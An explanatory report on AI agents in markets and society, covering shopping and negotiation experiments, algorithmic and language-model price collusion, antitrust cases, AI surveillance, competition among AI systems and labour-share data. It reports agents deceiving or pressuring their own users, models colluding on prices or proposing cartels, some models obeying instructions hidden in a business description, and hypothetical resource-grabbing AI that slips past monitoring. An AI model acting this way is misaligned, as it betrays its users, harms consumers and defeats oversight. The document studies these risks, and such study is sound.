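*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes or repairs, along with features such as parking. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the order's average price to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, a customer who wanted parking and whose order cost 10 dollars on average would gain 11 dollars from a suitable meal priced at 9, but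 lose 9 if the restaurant had no parking.

When the market showed assistants the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, which would reward businesses more for replying quickly than for being good or cheap. Some weaker models sent all their payments to a business that hid instructions in its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every such trick. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents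 can do, but they do show that easier search helps little when an agent doesn't compare what it finds.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade employees' real belongings. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents traded for a week without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one buyer received a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned.

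Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in parallel. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

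The extra deals suggest that better agents create some value, but the price differences are transfers from people with worse agents. People with Haiku agents hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus agents rated theirs at 4.05. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so agents working for competing companies could produce larger gaps.

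The user's involvement also matters. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. Some agents received a written description of what their user wanted. Others could consult their user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the final deal.

| User's involvement | Change in that side's payout compared with no user |
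|---|---|
| Gives only neutral stock replies | −0.3% |
| Gives guidance at the start only | +7.0% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |

The gains were largest in games about a single price (36 percent) or the division of a fixed sum (26 percent). There was no clear effect in two games where both players could gain by trading items they valued differently. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come at the expense of the other side, which had no user to consult, and would probably shrink if both sides had one.

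*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that human involvement could also reduce shared gains. In group negotiations, participants did better overall when an AI delegate could make offers for them, but not when AI only advised or coached them. People changed or ignored good recommendations and went back to cautious offers. When delegates made the offers, even people who did not use AI made better trades. Participants still preferred the adviser.

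Agents can also fail to refuse a bad deal, and an outside option protects people only if whoever bargains for them will use it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which experts know more than their customers about what the customers need, as in car repair. AI agents took part more often than people had in the same experiment, but their trade was concentrated among fewer sellers. Some customers' agents kept going back to experts although they would have earned more by staying out, and some experts' agents traded at a loss.

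### Agents that serve their provider

An agent that bargains well may also be doing so for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent would know the shop's stock better and need no setup, but it might steer customers towards products that earn the shop more, or never mention a cheaper rival. An independent agent has less reason to do this, although platforms can restrict its access, and one that is free to use might depend on advertising.

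Krier expects competition to solve most of this, because users who can switch agents very easily will abandon those that exploit them, and providers will compete to be loyal. This works only if users notice the exploitation. Pan and colleagues found that in 14.3 percent of games, agents misled or pressured the user they represented, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52 or inventing a deadline. This behaviour was unrelated to the payout, so a user who looked only at the final price would miss it.

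Independent tests could help if they examined what agents tell their users as well as the deals they make. Without such tests, users would find it hard to compare results. Participants in Project Deal saw their agents' results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one set. Even so, 11 of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their Haiku results.

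## When the difficulty of acting together protects the public

Adam Smith wrote that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation turning to some plan to raise prices. Such plans often fail because the participants struggle to act together, so transaction costs obstruct harmful agreements as well as useful ones. AI agents that helped 40 households make a deal with a polluter could also help a few firms keep prices high, or a few people control a government.

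### Why cartels tend to break up

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high instead of competing. The agreement is usually illegal, so members cannot ask a court to enforce it and have to stop one another from cheating.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a month at an agreed high price, or 6 if they compete. A station that undercuts the other earns 16 until the other notices, and after that both compete. If noticing takes a month, the cheat gains 6 once and then loses 4 in every later month. Cheating doesn't pay if

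4 × δ / (1 − δ) > 6

where δ, the discount factor, is what a dollar next month is worth to the station today. The left side adds up all the future losses at today's value. It is 36 when δ is 0.9 but only 4 when δ is 0.5, and the two sides are equal when δ is 0.6. A firm that is short of cash, or expects the market to change soon, has a low δ and is an unreliable partner.

Slow detection also weakens a cartel. If the other station takes k months to notice a price cut, the condition becomes δ^k > 0.6. With a δ of 0.8, the agreement survives a delay of two months but not three. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes removes nearly all of this delay.

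Sellers who agree to keep prices high are more tempted to cheat when there are more of them, because each has a smaller share of the profit and more customers to take from the others. Suppose the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. An agreement among n sellers can then last only if δ, the value they place on a dollar of profit next period relative to a dollar now, is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. Employers who agree to hold down wages are similarly tempted to attract workers by offering more, as lords were when the plague left them short of peasants.

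### Pricing programs that learn to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to collude without instructions to do so. Two simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, a method based on trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last period and a column for each of 15 prices it could charge now. Every cell held an estimate of future profit, which the program updated after using it:

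new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The last term lets a program learn about retaliation. If undercutting today leads to a price war tomorrow, tomorrow's best estimate is low, which lowers the estimate for undercutting.

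The programs' profits reached 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is a monopolist's profit. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Profits fell to 0.16 on the same scale when δ, the weight the programs placed on future profits, was set to 0.35, which is too low for the threat of a price war to deter undercutting in this market. This suggests that prices stayed high because of retaliation, not because the programs had failed to find the competitive price.

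The programs needed about 850,000 periods in a typical setting, which is too slow for most real markets. Other learning methods may not collude at all. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, including each method against itself, 25 ended close to the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB against itself, which kept prices near the maximum.

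### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified.

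Stations that adopted the software might have been about to raise their margins anyway. To account for this, the study predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, assuming that headquarters often helped to pay. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did, but did not rise where only some adopted.

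Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, although better demand forecasts should have helped them too, so the software probably raised margins by weakening competition. Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to match a price rise, as one would expect if they were punishing undercutting. But the researchers could not examine the programs or tell whether rival stations used the same one.

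### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long learning period, because they are already trained when they enter the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 periods, the agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, wrote notes for their next turn, and set a price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They could not communicate, yet they soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

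Small differences in the instructions had large effects. Some agents were reminded that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Others were instead reminded again to put profit first. These agents charged considerably more, and together they earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

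Real competitors differ more than two copies of one model do. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using the open model DeepSeek-R1 for most of them. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
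| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the cartel condition. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, and a seller with poor data cannot tell when a rival has cheated. Two results do not fit. Three agents charged higher prices than two did, and a gap in ability between sellers did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

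How a firm connects a model to the market can also affect prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high, even when the products were identical. Other agents received only a summary and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each price. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level. When different kinds of agent competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would miss these effects.

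More capable models may be better at keeping prices up. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) compared models with human sellers and found that models with reasoning abilities set substantially higher prices than people did, while models without them set low prices. Models that can communicate can also openly propose a cartel. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business.

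AI sellers can clearly keep prices high without being told to, but we know much less about how often they will in real markets, where sellers use different systems and new competitors can enter. Differences between sellers disrupted collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, but they may matter less to advanced AI, which could presumably work out what an unfamiliar rival was doing.

### What counts as an agreement

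High prices alone do not break American antitrust law, which requires an agreement between competitors. Recent cases depend on whether firms that use the same pricing software have made such an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests alleged that casino-hotels in Atlantic City sent their private prices and occupancy figures to one software company and accepted its recommended room rates about 90 percent of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal, holding that the guests had alleged enough for the case to continue. It did not decide whether the hotels had colluded.

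A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels and the same software company. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026). Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* explains the different outcomes mainly by what the guests alleged. Only the Atlantic City guests plausibly alleged that the software combined rivals' private data to recommend prices.

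The Third Circuit reasoned that collusion used to be difficult partly because firms had trouble communicating and checking compliance, and that software can solve both problems. It also cited a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker suggesting that software can make collusion harder. With better forecasts, a firm can predict when customers will pay most, which is when undercutting its rivals is most profitable. If a busy month raised the petrol station's gain from cheating from 6 to 40, a future loss of 36 would not deter it.

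This leaves open the case that Fish and colleagues studied, in which each firm has its own agent and the agents share nothing except public prices. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law in most countries. Courts are working out how to treat shared software, but the experiments suggest that sellers might not need it to coordinate.

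### Power with fewer people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Balance of power* (2025) that distance and the need to organise many people used to limit how large companies and states could grow. A ruler whose orders took weeks to reach a province had to rely on a governor, who could ignore them. In an organisation with thousands of staff, people have their own interests, and some will hide mistakes, form factions or leave to start a rival. Automation weakens this limit because a few people with machines can do what used to take thousands. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the number of cafés that headquarters can handle is the same kind of limit.

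These obstacles held back hospitals as well as armies, whether or not their purposes were good. But an abuse of power usually needs help from many people who would not benefit from it, and some of them may refuse, resign, work slowly or tell the public. Leaders who expect this have to persuade or pay people, and there are some orders they never give.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people needed to carry out an order matters. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do.

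| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real refusals are not independent, because one person's refusal can encourage others and fear can silence everyone. A leader can also often replace a person who refuses, and leaders have found enough people to carry out many terrible orders. Officials sometimes refuse lawful orders too, for example by denying a minority the services it is entitled to. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check, and it is weaker still when only ten people are needed to carry out an order.

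AI systems could refuse too, if their developers trained them to. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, so they would provide one chance of refusal instead of a thousand. If that model reliably refused unlawful orders, it could be a stronger check than people, but anyone who could retrain it could remove the check from every copy at once.

### The cost of watching people

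Watching a population has also required many helpers. If one officer can follow ten people, watching a million takes 100,000 officers, plus others to supervise them. AI that could read messages and recognise faces would greatly reduce the number of officers needed.

Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider how this would affect the balance between state and society. They discuss AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is narrower than advanced AI as defined here. They start from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state with cheap surveillance might become despotic, or private groups with powerful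 AI might become too capable for the state to govern.

Bullock and colleagues expect part of the change to come from inside government. AI could take over decisions in individual cases that now rely on officials' judgement. Agencies might then reorganise around AI systems, and citizens would make their views known in different ways. An agency could become fairer and faster this way but lose the officials who might have objected to a harmful policy.

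The clearest evidence on surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The study tested for cause using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually favoured protest had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products, including commercial ones, so political control and innovation supported each other.

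This study shows that AI has already made collective protest harder, even though the AI involved was far weaker than advanced AI. The study covers a state that had few other checks on its police, so it is weaker evidence about countries where courts and voters can limit what the police buy. In terms of the revolt condition, cheap surveillance lowers the chance that a revolt succeeds.

### The same tools in other hands

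Software can also help investigators. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that automated collusion leaves more evidence than traditional collusion. Each automated bid and each question to a model leaves a record. More people also know about the arrangement, because engineers, data scientists and sales staff worked on the software, and any of them can report it. In January 2026 the department paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, one million dollars for information about rigged bids in online car auctions. But these advantages would shrink if AI also wrote and maintained the pricing software, because fewer employees would know how it worked.

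As Clark and Ershov suggest, authorities could also test a pricing program in a simulated market before a firm uses it. They could reset the market and repeat the same price cut thousands of times, which is impossible with human managers. Given Bichler and colleagues' results, the test would need to copy how the firm uses the program and which rivals it faces.

Citizens could use AI to find others with the same complaint, organise a campaign, or read every contract that a city signs. But finding wrongdoing is not enough to stop it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a government used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the AI had flagged did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

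### What decides which effect is larger

The main obstacle for two petrol stations that want to keep prices high is noticing cheating and punishing it quickly, and pricing software does both well. AI also makes it easier to organise, and that alone should help the public more than cartels, because 10,000 residents need more help finding each other than two petrol stations do. But large groups still have to deal with members who leave the effort to others, and AI agents do not remove that temptation. People who oppose a government may also fear punishment, which cheap surveillance makes more likely.

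It also matters who has access to information. Germany publishes petrol prices, which lets pricing software monitor every rival. Assad and colleagues used the same data to detect the rise in margins. When firms pool private data instead, they can watch one another while customers and researchers see very little. A government could likewise record everything its citizens do and keep its own decisions secret. Making officials' decisions public and protecting citizens' privacy would shift power towards citizens, although somebody would have to enforce both.

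The public also needs independent organisations, such as courts, rival firms or opposition parties, that can act on what it finds. A cartel that raises prices can lose customers to a new seller with a different system. People cannot switch to another police force, so automated policing is more dangerous when one leader commands all of it than when several bodies control separate parts and can each refuse to cooperate.

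## Whether competition among AI systems would serve people

Competition among AI systems gives people alternatives, but it also changes which systems they have to choose from. The systems that grow fastest make up a growing share of the world, whether or not they treat people well.

Suppose two groups of AI companies start out equal in size. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year. The other spends 5 percent of its resources each year on things people value, such as clean rivers, so it grows by 90 percent a year. After 50 years the second group holds 7 percent of all resources, and after 100 years 0.6 percent.

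The second group's shrinking share does no harm by itself, since the group is still far richer than when it began. In Restrepo's model, wages could likewise rise while labour's share of income vanished. A shrinking share does harm if both groups need the same land and energy, or if the larger group can take what the smaller one has.

### Values that cost resources

Scott Alexander gave a well-known version of this worry in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay named after the god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. The argument has four steps:

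1. Protecting something people value, such as leisure or care for the weak, uses up resources.
2. A competitor that gives it up has more left for growth or weapons.
3. That competitor expands, and the others must copy it or lose ground.
4. The value therefore disappears, unless all the competitors agree to protect it or someone forces them to.

Step 1 has often been false, because spending on schools and decent wages paid for itself by producing skilled workers and willing soldiers. That spending would bring a much smaller return if advanced AI did the work and the fighting.

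Joe Carlsmith examined step 4 in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk at a July 2025 workshop on the world after human-level AI. Schaeffer (2025) recorded in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that Carlsmith distinguished competition that hurts all participants from competition in which having good values is a disadvantage.

An arms race hurts everyone in it. Suppose two states each have 100 to spend. If both spend 10 on weapons, each has 90 left for its citizens. If both spend 40, the military balance is the same, but each has only 60 left. Both would prefer the first outcome, so they have a reason to negotiate, and better technology for checking that promises are kept might help them succeed.

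It is harder to settle whether good values are a handicap. An AI system that wants to build hospitals can gather resources the same way as one that wants to make paper clips, then use them differently. The strategy-stealing assumption, as Carlsmith calls it, is that good agents can always do this. It could fail if the hospital-building system refuses to lie, or has to protect fragile human bodies while it competes. It could also fail against what he calls "locust-like" systems, which want only to grow and consume. Such a system might burn all of a region's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. A system that wanted to use those resources could not copy this without defeating its own purpose.

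Negotiation does not help against a locust, because it has no wish to stop. That leaves preventing anyone from creating such systems, or stopping them while they are small. Either requires considerable central control, which could itself become tyrannical. Carlsmith accepts this danger and still thinks the best futures would need some limits on competition, at least against locusts.

How much a small advantage in growth matters depends largely on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. If a group can hold its land and power stations with few resources, others can outgrow it without displacing it, but if attack takes fewer resources than defence, a lead of a few percent could eventually determine which groups survive.

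### Machines that make more of themselves

Markets might restrain such systems without central control, since firms want machines that make a profit. Ely and Szentes (2024) built a model to test this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms buy machines, choose how much electricity to give them, and sell what the machines produce. The AI in each machine decides how to split its output between new machines and goods for people. Machines last for one period, and each new machine inherits the software of the machine that made it. The supply of electricity is fixed.

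As an illustration, suppose a machine uses electricity that costs 2 to produce 3 units. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and 2 units of consumer goods. Now a copying error creates a variant that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of consumer goods. If nothing stops the variants from multiplying, there will be 117 times as many after 50 generations.

Prices can stop the variant if buyers can read its software, because its copies may then sell for nothing. Running the variant would then earn a firm only 1.9, from consumer goods, and electricity costs 2, so the firm does better to leave it switched off. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient economy can be stable in this case, but only if the price of variants does fall. If variants sold for the same price as efficient machines, firms would break even on both and have no reason to switch the variants off.

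If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all machines sell for the same price. Variants spread, and in the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines. There are so many of them that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself. People consume nothing, even though every firm is still maximising its profit and every market clears.

The most realistic case lies in between, with buyers who see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. An efficient machine then never reads above 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap the copies of any machine that does. A variant that makes h copies grows in each generation by a factor of

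h × G(1 + a − h)

where a is the largest possible error and G gives the probability that the variant's reading stays within the normal range. The result depends on how common errors close to the maximum are.

| Copies per machine | Growth factor if large errors are rare | Growth factor if all errors are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

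A variant spreads if its factor is above 1. Buyers catch greedy variants in both columns, but in the first they catch the variant with 1.01 copies only once in 200 times, too rarely to offset its extra copies. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum, as in the first column. They prove that under that assumption some small variant always spreads, however accurate the readings are, and that the only stable outcome is again no consumption.

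The theorem compares possible end points, not how long it would take to reach them. In this example, the fastest variant needs about 140 generations to double. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 14,000. Better monitoring could therefore greatly slow the spread of such variants, even if it never made the economy stable.

The result also depends on how little buyers can do. They judge each machine by a single reading, but the average of 100 related machines would probably reveal an excess of 1 percent. Nobody in the model can correct the software either. In practice, a company can compare a program bit by bit with an approved original, without understanding how it works, and reject any copy that differs. This would stop copying errors from accumulating. It would not help if the approved system already favoured its own growth, or if AI systems designed new successors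 instead of copying themselves. The model is most worrying in the last case, because there would be no original to compare the successors with.

### How competition can produce cooperation

David Duvenaud, who helped to organise the July workshop, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after human-level AI. At the next workshop, in December 2025, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was more hopeful about competition.

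Millidge pointed out that fierce competition has already produced creatures with values. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Human kindness and loyalty evolved under competition because people who worked together could defeat people who did not. Anger at cheats helped keep such groups together. On this view, competition among AI systems might produce something similar.

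It would do so only under certain conditions, and AI systems would probably meet some of them better than others.

Power has to be roughly equal, so that a group can restrain any one member. If one system controls 30 percent of all resources and seven others control 10 percent each, the seven together can outmatch it, but they cannot if it controls 60 percent. Whether AI systems would meet this condition depends on who owns the computing capacity and whether a system can turn a small lead into a larger one.

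Cooperation also requires that both sides benefit and expect to meet again. AI systems could trade as people do, and they could last much longer than a human career, which would give them more to lose from a broken relationship. But people have plenty of room for trade because they want many different things, and AI systems with narrow goals might have much less. If one system wanted only paper clips and another wanted only staples, they would mostly compete for the same steel.

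AI systems that remember everything should find it easy to keep track of reputations, but reputations work only if a cheat cannot escape its record. An AI system that breaks a promise might start again under a new name, which a person cannot easily do, so reputations would need some reliable proof of identity.

Cheats must also face punishment. AI systems may be able to read one another's internal workings, which would make lies much easier to detect than they are among people. Ely and Szentes's result is a reason for caution, since monitoring that catches nearly all large deviations can still miss small ones that benefit the cheat.

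The last condition is that nobody can calculate the best action in every case. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out each time whether a theft would succeed. A system that could work this out might cooperate for years and then steal as soon as it was safe. Calculation always uses resources, and a clever rival is hard to predict, so even very capable systems might keep some simple rules, though they would need them less than people do.

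AI systems could also cooperate so closely that they stopped competing. A system could expand by sending out copies of itself, which would spare it the disloyal governors who held back earlier rulers. It could also merge with a rival by combining their goals. Millidge accepts that this might end with one dominant system. Everyone else would then depend on that system's values, because no competitor would be left to keep it in check.

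### Cooperation that leaves people out

AI systems could be trustworthy towards one another without being kind to people, just as a farmer, a feed company and a supermarket can cooperate honestly for decades without benefiting the chickens. The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high were already cooperating at their customers' expense.

The conditions for cooperation look much worse between AI systems and people than among AI systems. People would have less power, and their work would be worth no more than the computing capacity needed to do the same work. They would remember less and react more slowly, and they could not read an AI system's internal workings without help from another AI system. A system that cooperated only when it benefited would have little reason to cooperate with people.

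Competition among AI systems could still serve people if people owned the systems or if the systems cared about them. Carlsmith compares this to parents hiring a guard to protect their children, where the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. People would not need to compete as workers if capable AI systems competed on their behalf, although this assumes the systems would stay loyal.

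Millidge suggests making as many AI systems as possible care about people, even if their values differ in other ways. If most of them did, they could act together against a system that threatened people. He also hopes that people could take part more directly by connecting their brains to computers, but the technology is still far from allowing people to think together with AI.

Suppose the companies that spend 5 percent of their resources on people start with 80 percent of the total instead of half. If they only compete, they lose their majority after about 27 years. Before then, they would need to set rules that also bound the other companies, such as a tax that made everyone contribute the same 5 percent. The faster companies would then lose their advantage, and people would no longer depend on which group grew faster.

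### When states compete

No authority can impose such a tax on rival states. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) argues that competition limits which kinds of state can exist. A state's institutions affect both how well its citizens live and how well it competes. States that fall too far behind are conquered, lose influence or copy their rivals.

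A new technology can therefore make people worse off even if it also makes better societies possible. In this illustration, a state survives only if it is at least 80 percent as strong as the strongest state.

| | Citizens' welfare | Strength | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: open society | 8 | 50 | Yes |
| Before AI: autocracy | 3 | 45 | Yes |
| With AI: open society | 9 | 60 | No |
| With AI: automated autocracy | 2 | 80 | Yes |

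AI improves the open society in both respects, but it strengthens the autocracy more. An open society with a strength of 64 would have survived, so the outcome depends on the size of the gap. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology only makes changes possible, and that military and economic competition pushes societies to make them.

Metal weapons have at different times concentrated power and spread it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite came to dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Mass infantry replaced the chariot-riding elite, and economic inequality fell. An army of machines would probably concentrate power as bronze did, since whoever could afford the machines would need few soldiers.

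*Technological Change and the International System* provides more systematic evidence that competition makes states adopt technology. It finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. This supports one step of the argument but does not show that people suffered, since many of those technologies, such as electricity, also improved their lives.

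Competition between states may not keep power divided either. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, model societies that expand through conflict. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards a single dominant power. In their example, that power has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. People would then suffer through the conflict and still lack the protection that rival states might have given them.

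Schaeffer heard MacInnes present the argument at the July workshop and could not tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The claim that competition can reduce welfare is close to a platitude. It is more useful to say when competition does so, which depends on how far the strongest kind of state is from the kind that treats people best, and on how weak a state can be and still survive.

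Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied to MacInnes at the same workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread, to argue that competition can settle into a pattern that preserves citizens' welfare. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, this can happen under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

Two states might manage this more easily than 20, just as a cartel of two firms is more stable than a large one. Each state could keep its citizens' protections only as long as the other did.

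Two states would still have to quickly notice changes in each other. Each can easily see whether the other holds elections or pays pensions, but it would be much harder to see whether the other's army had been reprogrammed to obey a single leader.

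## How to measure whether the conditions are weakening

No official statistic directly measures labour scarcity, dispersed information or transaction costs. Anyone checking whether these conditions are weakening has to rely on indirect signs, most of which also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The best recent data come from the United States.

### Workers' share of income

American workers received 53.0 percent of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), this is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share can be written as

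labour share = hourly pay / (price of output × output per hour)

so it falls when pay, adjusted for prices, grows more slowly than productivity. Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent and productivity rose 2.1 percent. Workers could buy slightly more with an hour's pay, even as their share of output fell.

Small changes in labour's share of output mean little, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its figures. Its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), and its next was 53.7 percent (Quartz, *US worker productivity first quarter 2026 revised lower*, 2026). BLS (2026) then put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, but it must have revised that figure upwards, since it later called 53.0 percent the lowest level on record. The longer decline is too large to attribute to revisions. The share has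 averaged about 55.6 percent this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026).

The level also depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports a Commerce Department figure of 49.6 percent for the same quarter, measured against all income in the economy. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) gives an International Labour Organization figure of 55.8 percent for the United States. It therefore makes sense to follow one series over time rather than compare levels across series.

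Workers' share of output can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In Turkey, it fell from 40.2 percent in 2016 to 26.1 percent in 2022, then recovered to 36.9 percent by 2024. In the United States, it peaked at about 58 percent in 1970, by the Commerce Department's measure. Economists attribute its long decline since then to cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very productive companies. Accounting also explains some of the decline, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their income as business profits, which the department doesn't count as pay.

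The AI boom can lower workers' share of income without replacing any workers. Suppose a retailer earns 80 and pays out 70 percent of it in wages, while a chip maker earns 20 and pays out 30 percent. Workers receive 62 percent of the total. If the chip maker's income doubles and both companies still pay the same percentages in wages, workers receive only 57 percent. This is probably part of what is happening. Technology companies now earn about 30 percent of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with less than 20 percent before the pandemic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

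AI could also lower the share even if everyone keeps working. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the newspaper that AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do, so a computer science graduate might still find a job but at a lower salary.

### Why low unemployment can hide weaker bargaining power

American unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026, which is low by historical standards. But the rate counts only people who are looking for work and have none. It doesn't show what employed people earn, or how easily they could find another job.

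Suppose a worker produces 60 dollars an hour for her employer, and a rival would pay her 50. If she and the employer split the difference, she earns 55. If AI makes her easier to replace and the rival's offer drops to 30, she earns 45. She has a job throughout, so unemployment does not change. Employers rarely cut pay openly, so the loss would show up over several years as smaller raises.

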